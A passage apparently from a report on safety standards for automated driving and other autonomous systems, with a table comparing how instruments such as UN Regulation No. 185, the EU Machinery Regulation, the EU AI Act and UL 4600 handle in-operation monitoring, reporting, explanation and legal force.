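Older standards have also moved towards monitoring in use. ISO (2022) added a clause on the operation phase to ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a detector's failure in glare. The newer *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, from BSI, includes post-deployment activities in its guidance for cars that drive themselves under set conditions. It exempts systems already in operation or development when it appeared, which reduces its effect on the fleets now carrying passengers.

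The table compares the instruments as of early December 2026.

| Instrument | Monitoring during operation | Reporting afterwards | Explanation, and to whom | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Fallback in the vehicle; manufacturer monitors the fleet | Safety-relevant occurrences, to authorities | Safety case and help with reading recorded data, to authorities | Not yet in force; objections possible until the end of January 2027 |
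| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Much the same | Much the same | Much the same | Only through national law |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Vehicle detects ODD exits and performs a minimal risk manoeuvre | In-use data, to approval authorities | Safety concept, to approval authorities | Binding for EU approval |
| Code for autonomous ships | ODD checks, alerts and monitoring of the link to shore | Logs on request; regular surveys | Causes of alerts, to operators; explainable software, to relevant personnel | Voluntary; mandatory version planned for 2032 |
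| EU Machinery Regulation | Supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines | Known risks, to authorities; decision records on request | Planned actions and reasons, to operators, where relevant | Binding from 20 January 2027 |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Speed, distance or force, depending on the application | No regular fleet reports | Instructions for use, but no reasons for decisions | Voluntary |
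| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 13, 14 and 72 | Event logs and human oversight | Provider's post-market monitoring | Help with interpreting outputs, to organisations using the system | High-risk duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028; mostly indirect for vehicles |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Measures for AI during operation | Field data feed back into development | Possible evidence, to engineers and assessors | Voluntary |
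| UL 4600 | Safety performance indicators | Field data feed back into the safety case | Structured safety argument, to assessors | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Supervision of AI components as one possible measure | No reporting duty | A property to consider, for engineers | Guidance only |
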